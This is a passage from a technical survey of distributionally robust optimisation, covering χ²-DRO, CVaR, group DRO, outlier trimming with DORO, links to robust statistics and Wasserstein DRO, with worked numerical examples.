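DRO with the χ²-divergence is thus a form of variance regularisation, which penalises a model for uneven losses. The worst case equals $\bar\ell+\sqrt r\,s$ as long as none of the required weights is negative, which for these ten losses holds up to a radius of about 5.4. At larger radii, the formula gives only an upper bound. *Distributionally Robust Submodular Maximization* (2018) states the corresponding condition for problems that maximise a reward.

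The difference matters because a direct penalty on the standard deviation can favour a model that does worse. When the formula would give an easy example a negative weight, raising that example's loss lowers the penalised total, because it makes the losses more even. A DRO adversary cannot use negative weights, so raising an example's loss never lowers the robust loss. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016) also notes that the variance penalty generally destroys convexity even when the loss is convex in θ, so an algorithm may get stuck far from the best solution. The robust loss stays convex and closely approximates the penalised one.

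Whether the radius should shrink as the sample grows depends on its purpose. A radius of $r = 4/n$ protects against an unrepresentative sample from an unchanged distribution. It lets the adversary add two standard errors to the mean. For 10,000 examples with the same mean and standard deviation as the ten above, the worst-case loss is 0.498, and it approaches 0.48 as $n$ grows. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, keep the radius fixed because they want protection against distribution shift. With $r = 1$, the worst-case loss stays at 1.36 however many examples there are.

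### The dual form

The adversary's problem has $n$ unknown weights, but an equivalent form has only two unknown numbers. Charge the adversary a price λ for each unit of budget and a price η for each unit of weight. He can then set each weight separately, by maximising $w(\ell_i-\eta) - \lambda\phi(w)$. The result is $\lambda\phi^*((\ell_i-\eta)/\lambda)$, where $\phi^*(u) = \sup_{w\ge0}\{uw-\phi(w)\}$. Adding the value of the budget and weight he is allowed, and choosing the prices that make the total smallest, gives the worst-case loss:

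$$\inf_{\lambda\ge 0,\;\eta}\left\{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \lambda\,\phi^*\!\left(\frac{\ell_i-\eta}{\lambda}\right) + \lambda r + \eta\right\}.$$

Training can now minimise over θ, λ and η together, with no adversary to simulate. For the χ²-divergence, the best λ has a formula, which leaves

$$\inf_{\eta}\left\{\sqrt{1+r}\,\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(\ell_i-\eta)_+^2\right)^{1/2}+\eta\right\},$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero. Only losses above η count. For the ten losses at $r=1$, the best η is −0.40, so all of them count. At $r=9$, any η between 1 and 3 is optimal and only the largest loss counts.

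Stronger protection also requires more data. Duchi and Namkoong study divergences for which $\phi(w)$ grows like $w^k$. A smaller $k$ penalises extreme weights less, which makes the uncertainty set larger. The gap between the learned model's worst-case loss and the smallest achievable one shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ for $k=2$, the χ² case, and roughly as $n^{-1/3}$ for $k=1.5$. Halving the gap therefore takes about four times as much data for $k=2$ and about eight times as much for $k=1.5$. Duchi and Namkoong prove that no method can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors.

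### Conditional value-at-risk

The simplest budget is a cap on each weight. If no example may count more than $1/\alpha$ times, the adversary gives that weight to the largest losses until he has used up the total. The worst-case loss is then the average loss on the worst fraction α of the data, which risk managers call the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). Its dual form is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \inf_\eta\left\{\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big]+\eta\right\}.$$

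With α = 0.2, the two worst of the ten examples each get weight 5 and the other eight get weight 0. The worst-case loss is $(5\times1.0+5\times3.0)/10 = 2.0$, the average of the worst 20%. The dual form gives the same value, since with η = 1 the average excess over η is 0.2, and $0.2/0.2 + 1 = 2$. With α = 1 the CVaR is the mean, 0.48, and with α = 0.1 it is the largest loss, 3.0.

CVaR at level α is an upper bound on the average loss of any group of people or cases that makes up at least a fraction α of the population, even if nobody has recorded who belongs to it. This is because singling out a group of size α is the same as giving its members weight $1/\alpha$ and everyone else weight 0, which is one of the reweightings CVaR allows. But the worst fifth of a data set usually consists of the hardest cases from many groups rather than a single real group, so the bound can be far above the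 loss of any group that might become more common.

Duchi and Namkoong analyse a case in which 90% of a population has values centred on 0 and 10% has values centred on 10, with equal noise, and one number has to predict them all under squared loss. ERM gives the overall mean, 1. As α falls towards zero, the CVaR solution moves to 5, halfway between the two centres, without any information about who belongs to which group. This reduces the prediction's distance from the smaller group's centre from 9 to 5, but increases its distance from the larger group's centre from 1 to 5.

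The decline in average performance can be small when the groups differ less. In one of Duchi and Namkoong's simulations with 2,000 training points, an input has an additional effect on the label only when its value is in the top 5%. As the radius grew, the 90th percentile of the loss fell while the average loss rose slightly. There is no general theory for choosing the divergence or radius. Among other options, they suggest dividing the training data into five groups by the size of the label, holding out a fifth of each group, and selecting the setting with the smallest loss on the worst held-out group.

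### Collapse under the 0–1 loss

In classification, people usually care about the error rate in deployment, which is the expected 0–1 loss. With that loss, reweighting individual examples does not change which classifier is best.

If a classifier has an error rate of 4%, all of its errors fit into the worst fifth of the data, so its CVaR at α = 0.2 is $0.04/0.2 = 20\%$. For a classifier with an error rate of 6%, the CVaR is 30%. This worst-case error rate is always five times the ordinary one, up to a limit of 100%, so minimising it selects the classifier with the lower ordinary error rate, as ERM does.

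Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove this for φ-divergence sets in general. The 0–1 loss has only two values, so the adversary does best by shifting weight from correct predictions to errors. The worst-case error rate therefore depends on how many errors there are, not on which examples they affect. The theorem requires that the adversary can weight every example independently and that the worst-case error rate is below 100%. At α = 0.2, classifiers with ordinary error rates of 25% and 30% both have a worst-case error rate of 100%, so the worst case doesn't distinguish them.

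Practitioners train with smoother losses because the 0–1 loss is hard to minimise. Hu and colleagues show that this does not restore robustness for many common choices, such as the logistic loss. If the model can represent any classifier and the training distribution is known exactly, DRO still leads to the best classifier for that distribution. With limited data and a limited model, a DRO solution for binary classification is also a solution of ERM with a steeper loss, in the sense that both procedures could stop there. The steeper loss can produce a different classifier from ordinary ERM because it gives more influence to badly misclassified examples, but these may be outliers. The collapse does not occur in regression, where training and evaluation usually use the same loss.

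The remedy that Hu and colleagues propose is to make the adversary weight whole groups. The two spam filters from the first section show why this helps. Filter A errs on 2% of ordinary messages and 30% of invoices, filter B errs on 6% of both, and invoices make up 5% of the mail. Let the adversary have a χ² budget of $r=1$:

| What the adversary can weight | Worst-case error, filter A | Worst-case error, filter B |
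|---|---|---|
| Individual messages | 21.5% | 29.7% |
| Ordinary mail and invoices as groups | 9.5% | 6.0% |

An adversary who can weight individual messages puts more weight on the ones a filter gets wrong, and A looks better because it makes fewer errors. If he can only change the share of invoices, he raises it from 5% to 27%, which makes A perform worse but doesn't affect B, so the minimax choice is B.

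Hu and colleagues compared the methods using linear classifiers, on eight data sets in which class frequencies could change and four in which subcategory frequencies could change. DRO over individual examples had a higher ordinary error rate than ERM in all twelve comparisons, though sometimes by very little, and improved the worst case over groups in only two. DRO over groups often improved the worst case considerably. On census income data, it lowered the worst-case error from 30.4% to 19.1% but raised the ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%. On satellite images, weighting the classes as groups raised the ordinary error from 25.2% to 32.2% and did not improve the worst case.

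### Group DRO

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, took the idea to neural networks. In group DRO, the training data fall into $m$ known groups, and the uncertainty set contains every mixture of them. Since the worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the largest loss, the problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g=1,\dots,m}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[\ell(\theta;x,y)],$$

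where $P_g$ is the distribution within group $g$. The practitioner needs to know each example's group during training but not in deployment.

Training only on whichever group is currently worst makes the procedure unstable. The algorithm instead keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and changes the weights gradually:

1. Estimate the loss $L_g$ of each group under the current model.
2. Multiply each $q_g$ by $\exp(\nu L_g)$, where ν is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
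3. Take a gradient step on the model's parameters, with each group's loss weighted by $q_g$.

If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, a step with ν = 0.1 changes the weights to 0.475 and 0.525. After ten steps with the same losses, the weights would be 0.27 and 0.73. For convex losses, the average of the models over $T$ steps approaches the minimax solution at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$, but neural networks have no such guarantee. Reweighting adds less than 5% to the computing time.

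Sagawa and colleagues built their groups around misleading correlations. Their Waterbirds data set places photographed birds on new backgrounds, usually water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land, and a network that relies on the background misclassifies them. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task is to recognise hair colour, and blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions, and the smallest group consists of pairs in which one sentence contains such a word but still follows from the other.

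At first, group DRO barely helped. With standard settings, networks trained by either method classified almost every training example correctly, even in the smallest groups. When every loss is close to zero, the largest group loss is too, so the adversary can barely increase the loss by reweighting the groups. But the training loss did not measure generalisation, which was poor for both methods. Each had an accuracy of only 41.1% on new blond men from CelebA.

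Strong regularisation changed this by preventing the network from fitting every training example, and the two methods then differed in where they made errors. With the penalty on large parameters set to 10,000 times its usual strength, the ERM network classified 35.7% of its worst group in the Waterbirds training data correctly, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. On new images, the figures were 21.3% and 84.6%. Stopping training early had a similar effect, and it also worked on MultiNLI, where the stronger penalty did not.

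The model still generalises less well on small groups than on large ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tuned constant, so that training would give more weight to small groups. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

Part of the benefit comes simply from giving small groups more weight. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* also compares group DRO with a baseline that samples every group equally often, after tuning the regularisation of each method. The table gives the accuracy on the worst group, with the average accuracy in brackets:

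| Data set | ERM | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

On the two image tasks, equal sampling achieves most of the improvement. On MultiNLI it does worse than ERM even on the worst group, because it overemphasises one rare group and neglects the others. Group DRO avoids this by lowering a group's relative weight once its loss is small.

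### Why weights can lose their effect

Like group DRO, other reweighting methods need regularisation. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, study every method that trains on a weighted average of the losses, whether the weights are fixed or change during training. They prove that, for models with more parameters than training examples, such methods can produce nearly the same model as ERM.

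The linear case shows why. Suppose a model with three parameters predicts $y$ as $\theta\cdot x$ and has two training examples, $x=(1,0,0)$ with label 1 and $x=(0,1,1)$ with label 2. Under squared loss, every gradient step adds some multiple of each training input to $\theta$, so if $\theta$ starts at zero, it always has the form $(a,b,b)$. The only vector of that form that fits both labels is $(1,1,1)$. Giving one example nine times the weight of the other changes how quickly $a$ and $b$ reach 1, but any weighting that brings the training error to zero still leads to $(1,1,1)$.

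Zhai and colleagues extend this to very wide neural networks trained with squared loss, for which the difference from ERM vanishes as the width grows. For linear classifiers with the logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, but their direction converges to that of the classifier with the largest margin between the boundary and the nearest examples. The example weights do not affect that direction either, provided none tends to zero. A mild penalty on the parameters does not help, because if the training error still falls to a small value ε, a wide network trained with squared loss differs from the ERM one by at most order $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

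As a demonstration, they trained linear models on five images of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1. ERM, equal weighting of the two digits and group DRO all converged to the same parameters, with or without a weak penalty. When the penalty was a hundred times stronger, the three models differed, but the training loss no longer fell to zero.

The theorems assume that training runs to convergence and, for neural networks, that the network is extremely wide. Real training runs can depart from the theorems. On Waterbirds, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% against 60.0% for ERM even with standard regularisation, though on CelebA there was no difference. Early stopping breaks the convergence assumption, which fits the gains Sagawa and colleagues obtained from it.

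If the final model depends on the training examples and the starting point but not on the weights, one remedy is to change the examples through data augmentation, or the starting point through pretraining on a large data set. Another is to change the loss so that the classifier leaves a wider margin around small groups. For a linear model trained to convergence, multiplying the model's outputs by a factor for each class moves the final boundary, but adding a constant to them only affects the path of training. A third remedy keeps the weights but replaces the logistic loss, which falls off exponentially for confident correct predictions, with one that falls off more slowly, as a power of the margin, so that the final direction depends on the weights.

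### Groups that change during training

In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of vanishing losses in group DRO by regrouping the examples as the model improves. They train language models on mathematical problems by reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, and training reinforces the successful attempts. The standard method gives every problem the same weight and number of attempts, which wastes effort on problems the model can already solve.

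They sort the problems into groups by how often at least one of eight recent attempts was correct. An adversary then raises the weight of groups with a high average loss. It uses the average because, with the total, a large group of easy problems could outweigh a small group of hard ones. When the model learns to solve a problem, the problem moves to an easier group, so the weighting adapts to the model's current weaknesses. In a separate version, the adversary gives harder problems more attempts instead of more weight, keeping the average number of attempts fixed.

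The first version raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts by 9.7%, 13.1% and 9.0% relative to the standard method, on models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters respectively. The second raised it by 10.6%, 10.6% and 9.2%. These are gains in average performance on mathematical benchmarks. The adversary here directs training effort, and the results do not measure how the models cope with distribution shift.

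### Shifts that no weights can produce

An adversary who can only reweight a sample cannot add new examples to it, so a vision model trained only on daytime images gets no guarantee for night images. Wasserstein sets can include new inputs because their adversary moves the examples instead of reweighting them. Group DRO is more restrictive than reweighting individual examples, since it also holds the distribution within each group fixed. For example, it covers an increase in the share of waterbirds on land, but not the appearance of unfamiliar species among them.

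The same limit applies to labels. For a reader looking for a flat, every article on holiday homes in the training data is labelled "not relevant". After the purchase, such articles become relevant, but the adversary cannot increase the weight of holiday-home articles labelled "relevant" because the training data contain none.

Reweighting can represent concept shift when the same input occurs with both labels. Suppose ten loan applicants have identical records, and nine repaid their loans while one defaulted. If the defaulter gets a weight of 5 and each of the others gets a weight of 5/9, the default rate for that record rises from 10% to 50%. With inputs as detailed as photographs, however, hardly any input occurs twice in a sample, so the adversary can rarely produce concept shift this way.

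Duchi and Namkoong simulated such a shift. They drew inputs with five coordinates, labelled them according to which side of a plane they fell on, and flipped 10% of the labels at random. They trained linear classifiers on 100 examples and tested them on data for which the plane had rotated. Because of the flips, each input can have either label, so a χ² set around the true training distribution can contain such rotations, and with the radius they used it contains those of up to about 25 degrees. ERM had the smallest average loss when the plane stayed where it was, but the order reversed as the rotation grew, and the most robust model did best under rotations well beyond any in its set. They measured the hinge loss, which is larger for more confident mistakes, so a smaller loss need not mean fewer errors.

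Reweighting can also go wrong when the uncertainty set does contain the shift. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) applied DRO to large data sets in which the shares of different groups changed, and found that it performed poorly and erratically. They identified outliers as one direct cause. In the example of ten losses above, the adversary gives the 3.0 the same weight whether it comes from an unusual type of patient who will be more common next year or from an X-ray that a clerk mislabelled.

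## Why outliers and future shifts call for opposite treatment

If the 3.0 comes from a clerk's mistake, the practitioner would do best to ignore that X-ray, which leaves a mean loss of 0.2 on the other nine examples. Training on the worst 20% would instead give the X-ray half of the total weight. But if the 3.0 comes from a type of patient who is about to become more common, ignoring it removes the only example that could teach the model about the change.

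### Who moves first

Blanchet and colleagues derive the two treatments from the order of events, which they describe as a game between a statistician and nature. In DRO the statistician moves first. Nature then picks the deployment distribution, and can pick the one that does most damage to her choice. She therefore prepares for an unfavourable distribution near the empirical distribution $\hat P_n$:

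$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal U(\hat P_n)}\;\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta;x,y)].$$

In robust statistics nature moves first, by contaminating the data, and cannot respond to what the statistician does next. The data still contain information about the clean distribution, so she can look for a favourable distribution that might lie behind them:

$$\min_\theta\;\min_{Q\in\mathcal R(\hat P_n)}\;\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta;x,y)].$$

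The rectification set $\mathcal R$ contains the distributions that the data might have had before contamination. For the ten losses, let $\mathcal R$ contain every distribution that remains after removing 10% of the weight. Minimising the mean loss over this set removes the loss of 3.0 and leaves a mean of 0.2. Maximising it would remove one of the 0.1 losses and leave a mean of 0.52.

Nan Jiang and Weijun Xie showed that the median has this min-min form. The statistician minimises $\sum_i w_i(\theta-x_i)^2$ over both θ and the positive weights $w_i$, subject to $\sum_i 1/w_i = n^2$. For a fixed θ, the best weights are proportional to $1/|\theta-x_i|$. The sum then equals the square of the average distance $|\theta-x_i|$, which is smallest at the median. Among the six temperature readings, the 60 gets 1/200 of the weight of the 9.8.

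The case for choosing the favourable distribution is that a good model fits clean data well, so its largest losses probably come from contamination. But a bad model can also look good if the statistician can discard the examples it fails on. Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, call min-min antithetical to a robust formulation. In their view, its supporters justify it by its resemblance to known robust estimators, without deriving any protection from first principles.

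Blanchet and colleagues give one direct guarantee for the min-min estimate of a mean. Its error is of the smallest possible order if $\mathcal R$ contains only distributions whose mean barely changes when a small fraction of the data is removed, and if the clean data have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. The protection comes from these assumptions about the clean data. Min-min problems are typically non-convex, which makes them harder to solve than many DRO problems.

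### Trimming before taking the worst case

A clinic may face both problems at once, with mislabelled X-rays in August and different patients in January. DORO, the method that Zhai and colleagues proposed in 2021, first trims the data and then takes the worst case:

$$\min_\theta\;\min_{P'}\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal U(P')}\;\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta;x,y)].$$

Here $P'$ ranges over the distributions that remain after removing a fraction ε of the training weight. With ε = 0.1, DORO drops the example with loss 3.0. The worst fifth of the remaining nine examples has a weight of 1.8 examples, made up of the example with loss 1.0 and four-fifths of an example with loss 0.1, so the DORO loss is $(1.0+0.08)/1.8 = 0.6$.

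| Method | Share of weight on the 3.0 | Resulting loss |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10% | 0.48 |
| Trimming the top 10% | 0 | 0.2 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 50% | 2.0 |
| DORO, trimming 10%, then worst 20% | 0 | 0.6 |

In practice, the algorithm sorts the examples in each batch by loss, drops those with the highest losses and takes a DRO step on the rest. A dropped example can return later if its loss falls.

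To test whether outliers explain DRO's poor results, Zhai and colleagues used COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether an offender will reoffend within two years. Both CVaR and χ²-DRO were less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply during training even though the loss they minimised fell steadily. The researchers then trained a model with ERM and removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, and did this five times. On the remaining 4,049 examples, both DRO methods were accurate and stable. This is weak evidence by itself, because the procedure removes hard examples as well as wrong ones. But when the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels, both DRO methods became much worse and ERM only slightly worse.

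They then compared the methods on COMPAS, on hair colour in CelebA, and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which the task is to recognise toxic ones. The training algorithms did not know the groups. The table gives the accuracy on the worst group, with the average accuracy in brackets:

| Data set | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% (69.3%) | 68.2% (68.5%) | 69.1% (69.4%) |
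| CelebA | 53.9% (95.0%) | 66.4% (82.8%) | 72.2% (92.9%) |
| CivilComments | 64.6% (92.0%) | 63.9% (89.1%) | 68.0% (90.5%) |

On CelebA, trimming recovered most of the average accuracy that CVaR had lost and also improved worst-group accuracy. The χ² version gained much less, as its worst-group accuracy rose from 67.8% to 68.3%, well within the margin of error, and its average accuracy fell.

The right amount of trimming is hard to choose. The smallest CelebA group makes up about 0.8% of the data, so trimming the highest 1% of losses could remove all of it. With both CVaR and χ², worst-group accuracy was highest at ε = 0.005 and fell when ε became too large. The method is meant for unknown groups, so it is a serious limitation that the researchers selected their final models by worst-group accuracy on validation data with known groups, and that none of the rules they tried without group labels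 worked satisfactorily.

DORO also comes with a loose guarantee. If the mean squared loss is at most $\sigma^2$ and every group makes up at least a fraction α of the clean data, the worst group's expected loss is at most the larger of three times the DORO loss and $(3\sigma/\alpha)\sqrt{\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)}$. For α = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, the second term is already 1.5σ.

### Keeping contamination and shift apart

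Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, propose two checks for any method that combines the two kinds of robustness: it should reduce to ordinary robust estimation when there is no shift, and to ordinary DRO when there are no outliers.

Outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO, an earlier method, fails the first check. Its single uncertainty set contains the distributions reachable by changing a fraction ε of the data arbitrarily and moving the rest a little. This set contains the clean distribution, so the worst-case loss is a valid upper bound. But when the allowed movement shrinks to zero, the method becomes a variant of CVaR. For the ten losses and ε = 0.1, this variant keeps the 3.0 and drops one of the 0.1 losses, giving the 0.52 calculated above. Li and colleagues conclude that the method is better suited to outliers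 in deployment than to outliers in the training data.

Their own method places the uncertainty set around the clean distribution $P$, although the statistician sees only a sample in which an adversary has replaced a fraction ε of the points. They study linear models with weights $w$ and a convex loss whose slope is at most ζ. Nature may move the inputs by an average distance of at most ρ but may not change the labels. The worst-case loss then has a simple form:

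$$\mathbb E_P[\ell(w;x,y)] + \rho\,\zeta\,\|w\|.$$

The second term depends on the model but not on the data, so outliers cannot affect it. The algorithm therefore only has to minimise an expected loss from contaminated data. At each step it needs a weighted average of the inputs, which it computes with a robust method similar to the filter of Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues. For inputs with bounded variance, the resulting worst-case loss is within order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the best achievable, with no extra factor for the dimension. DORO has no comparable result for its algorithm, because its bounds apply to the exact minimiser of the DORO loss, which the algorithm may not find. But people can use DORO with neural networks, while the guarantee of Li and colleagues is limited to linear models.

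Such corrections are needed even with more data. In simulated regressions with outliers, *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026) found that standard Wasserstein DRO barely improved as the sample grew, because its uncertainty set stayed centred on contaminated data. A version based on the median of means, which splits the data into blocks and takes the median of the block averages, performed almost equally well however extreme the outliers became.

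In *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) extend the DORO approach to models of how long patients survive. The usual loss for these models compares each patient who dies with everyone still under observation at that time. Removing one patient changes the losses of others, so simply sorting and trimming the losses no longer works. Their algorithm instead adjusts the trimming weights and the worst-case weights together, in small steps.

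In one simulation, one of two risk factors raised the risk of death in 90% of the training data and lowered it in 8%, and the remaining 2% were outliers. Models were scored on how often they ranked two patients in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. The standard model scored about 0.55 on its worst group. Worst-case training fluctuated widely without trimming, but trimming with ε = 0.05 made it stable, and it reached about 0.70.

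The results on real patients are mixed. With linear models on breast cancer data, the method scored 0.613 on the worst group, compared with 0.574 for χ²-DRO and 0.501 for a standard model. On a second data set the scores were 0.631, 0.626 and 0.618, in the same order, and these differences were much smaller than the variation between runs. The method also predicted survival probabilities less accurately than the standard model on that data set. Both experiments used artificial outliers. However, Kim and colleagues chose their settings without group labels, using the loss on the worst part of the validation data.

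### Uncertainty sets as confidence sets

Why does DRO emphasise examples that a robust statistician would reject? Chan and colleagues trace this to a missing assumption about the clean distribution. They treat the uncertainty set as a confidence set. An adversary changes the clean distribution $P$ by at most ε in total variation, the statistician draws her sample from the result, and the set must contain $P$ with a probability that approaches 1 at an exponential rate $r$. Their set is

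$$\{P : \text{there is a } Q \text{ with } \mathrm{KL}(\hat P_n, Q)\le r \text{ and } \mathrm{TV}(Q,P)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

The KL condition allows for the randomness of the sample, and the total variation condition allows for the corruption. Chan and colleagues prove that every confidence set with this guarantee that varies continuously with the data must contain this one. For continuous data, this set must be slightly larger to meet the guarantee.

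Even this smallest set contains every mixture of $\hat P_n$ with a fraction ε of some extreme outcome, so the worst-case loss is at least $(1-\varepsilon)$ times the average loss plus ε times the largest possible loss. If the largest possible loss is 10 and ε = 0.1, the worst-case loss for the ten losses is at least $0.9\times0.48 + 0.1\times10 = 1.43$. If losses have no upper limit, the worst-case loss is infinite.

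Without further knowledge, the statistician cannot rule out such mixtures, because a rare extreme outcome may be genuine. But suppose she knows that her temperature sensor's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.2. Then a reading of 60 cannot come from a tank at 10 degrees, and restricting the set to normal distributions of this kind removes the extreme mixtures.

Chan and colleagues analyse this restriction for one-dimensional data from a distribution with a known shape and an unknown centre. The restricted set is never wider than the best fixed-width interval around a Huber estimator, and in the worst case the two are equally wide. In one example with normal data, the Huber interval runs from −2 to 2. The restricted set consists of two pieces, from −2 to −0.83 and from 0.83 to 2, because the data are compatible with a centre on either side but not in the middle.

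DRO's conservatism can therefore come from knowing nothing about the distribution's shape, rather than from maximising over a set. This answers the question for corrupted training data, but it does not show how to prepare for a later change. If the heater jams and the tank goes from 10 to 60 degrees, the readings are still normally distributed, but the total variation distance between the old and new distributions is almost 1, so a set with a small ε would not contain the new one. The restricted set is also generally too hard to compute, and it is difficult to name a believable family of distributions for data such as X-rays.

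### What DRO shares with Huber's work

Huber's 1964 paper already contains a neighbourhood of distributions, a minimax criterion and a least favourable distribution. Some recent work on DRO adopts them directly. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses Huber's contamination model as an uncertainty set for outliers that appear in deployment. Because the worst-case loss can again be infinite, the method restricts the adversary using a region estimated from the data.

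But DRO is not simply a continuation of robust statistics. Scarf applied a minimax rule to a set of distributions in 1958, six years before Huber's paper. The worst distribution also has a different role in Huber's minimax problem than in DRO. Huber compares estimators before any data arrive, and the worst contamination determines which data they will receive but doesn't change the quantity they must estimate. The min-min formula describes what the statistician can do once a particular contaminated sample has arrived. In DRO, the model has to perform on the worst distribution itself.

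The Huber loss and χ²-DRO treat large errors in opposite ways. The Huber loss caps the influence that an example with a large prediction error $u$ has on the fit. Under squared loss, this influence is proportional to $u$, and the adversary in χ²-DRO multiplies it by a weight that rises with the loss, and hence with $u^2$. For large errors, the influence therefore grows roughly as $u^3$.

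## Distributionally robust optimisation by moving the data

In Wasserstein DRO, the adversary changes the training examples instead of their weights. Turning an example $z$ into $z'$ costs him $c(z',z)$, and his average cost over the data must not exceed the radius $r$. The uncertainty set is

$$\mathcal U=\{Q: W_c(Q,\hat P_n)\le r\},\qquad W_c(Q,\hat P_n)=\inf_\gamma\; \mathbb E_{(z',z)\sim\gamma}[c(z',z)],$$

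where γ ranges over the plans for turning the empirical distribution $\hat P_n$ into $Q$. If the transport cost $c$ is a distance, $W_c$ is the Wasserstein distance $W_1$ from the first section.

The point $z'$ does not have to be in the sample, so a large enough Wasserstein set around a sample of daytime images includes darker versions of them, unlike a KL set. In *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, Gao and Kleywegt illustrate another advantage over KL sets with a camera that loses some contrast. They compare the grey levels in its photograph with those of the true scene and those of a picture too dark to make out. By KL divergence, the true scene is further from the photograph (5.05) than the dark picture is (2.33), so any KL set around the photograph that contains the true scene also contains the dark picture. The Wasserstein distance is 30.7 for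 the true scene and 84.0 for the dark picture, so a Wasserstein set with a radius between these values contains the true scene but not the dark picture.

The cost function also determines whether the adversary can change labels. If changing a label costs 1, a radius of 0.05 lets him change 5% of them. He could relabel some holiday-home articles as "relevant", which the reweighting adversary could not do. If the cost is infinite, he can only move inputs. This can still change the relation between input and label, because an input keeps its label even if he moves it to a region where a different label is more common.

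### A price on movement

Suppose the adversary sends example $z_i$ to a random destination with distribution $Q_i$. He solves

$$\max_{Q_1,\dots,Q_n}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E_{z\sim Q_i}[\ell(\theta;z)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E_{z\sim Q_i}[c(z,z_i)]\le r.$$

This is a search over all distributions, but three steps reduce it to one unknown number and a separate search for each example:

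1. Charge the adversary a price $\lambda\ge0$ per unit of transport cost and give him a credit of $\lambda r$. If he stays within the budget, the credit covers the charge, so the expected loss plus what is left of the credit is at least the expected loss.
2. Drop the budget and keep the price. The adversary can now treat each example separately, and does best by moving $z_i$ to wherever $\ell(\theta;z)-\lambda c(z,z_i)$ is greatest.
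3. The resulting total is an upper bound on the worst-case loss at every price, so choose the price that makes it smallest.

The result is the dual form:

$$\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\left\{\lambda r+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sup_z\big[\ell(\theta;z)-\lambda c(z,z_i)\big]\right\}.$$

These steps prove only that the worst-case loss is no larger than this value. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) proved that the two are equal for $W_1$ and any loss that is the maximum of finitely many concave functions, and turned the problem into a finite convex programme. Two papers released within days of each other in 2016 extended the result to much more general losses and to reference distributions other than a sample. Gao and Kleywegt covered costs that are powers of a distance, and *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*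 (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) covered almost any cost function. If the optimal multiplier on the budget constraint is positive, a worst-case plan uses the whole budget. If it is zero, the budget is large enough to move every example to the point with the greatest loss.

Suppose a classifier correctly classifies ten training examples, which lie at distances 0.1, 0.2, …, 1.0 from its decision boundary. An example that reaches the boundary counts as an error. The adversary may move the examples by an average distance of $r=0.1$, or 1.0 in total. With a penalty of $\lambda=2.2$ per unit of distance, the adversary gains from moving an example to the boundary if its distance is less than $1/2.2\approx0.45$, so he moves the four nearest. Their distances add up to exactly 1.0, and the worst-case error rate is 40%. The dual form also gives 40%, since $\lambda r$ is 0.22 and the four examples contribute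 0.18 to the average over all ten.

With $r=0.12$, he has 0.2 left after moving those four, which is enough to move two-fifths of the weight of the fifth example, so the worst-case error rate is 44%. Gao and Kleywegt show that whenever a worst distribution exists, there is one that splits at most one example in this way, so it has at most $n+1$ points.

Now take a second classifier that also makes no errors but keeps all ten examples at a distance of 0.5 from the boundary. The same budget of 1.0 can move only two of them across it, so the worst-case error rate is 20%. Reweighting individual examples cannot distinguish these two classifiers, because neither makes any errors that an adversary could weight more heavily. Wasserstein DRO can distinguish them even with the 0–1 loss, because it accounts for the examples' distance from the boundary.

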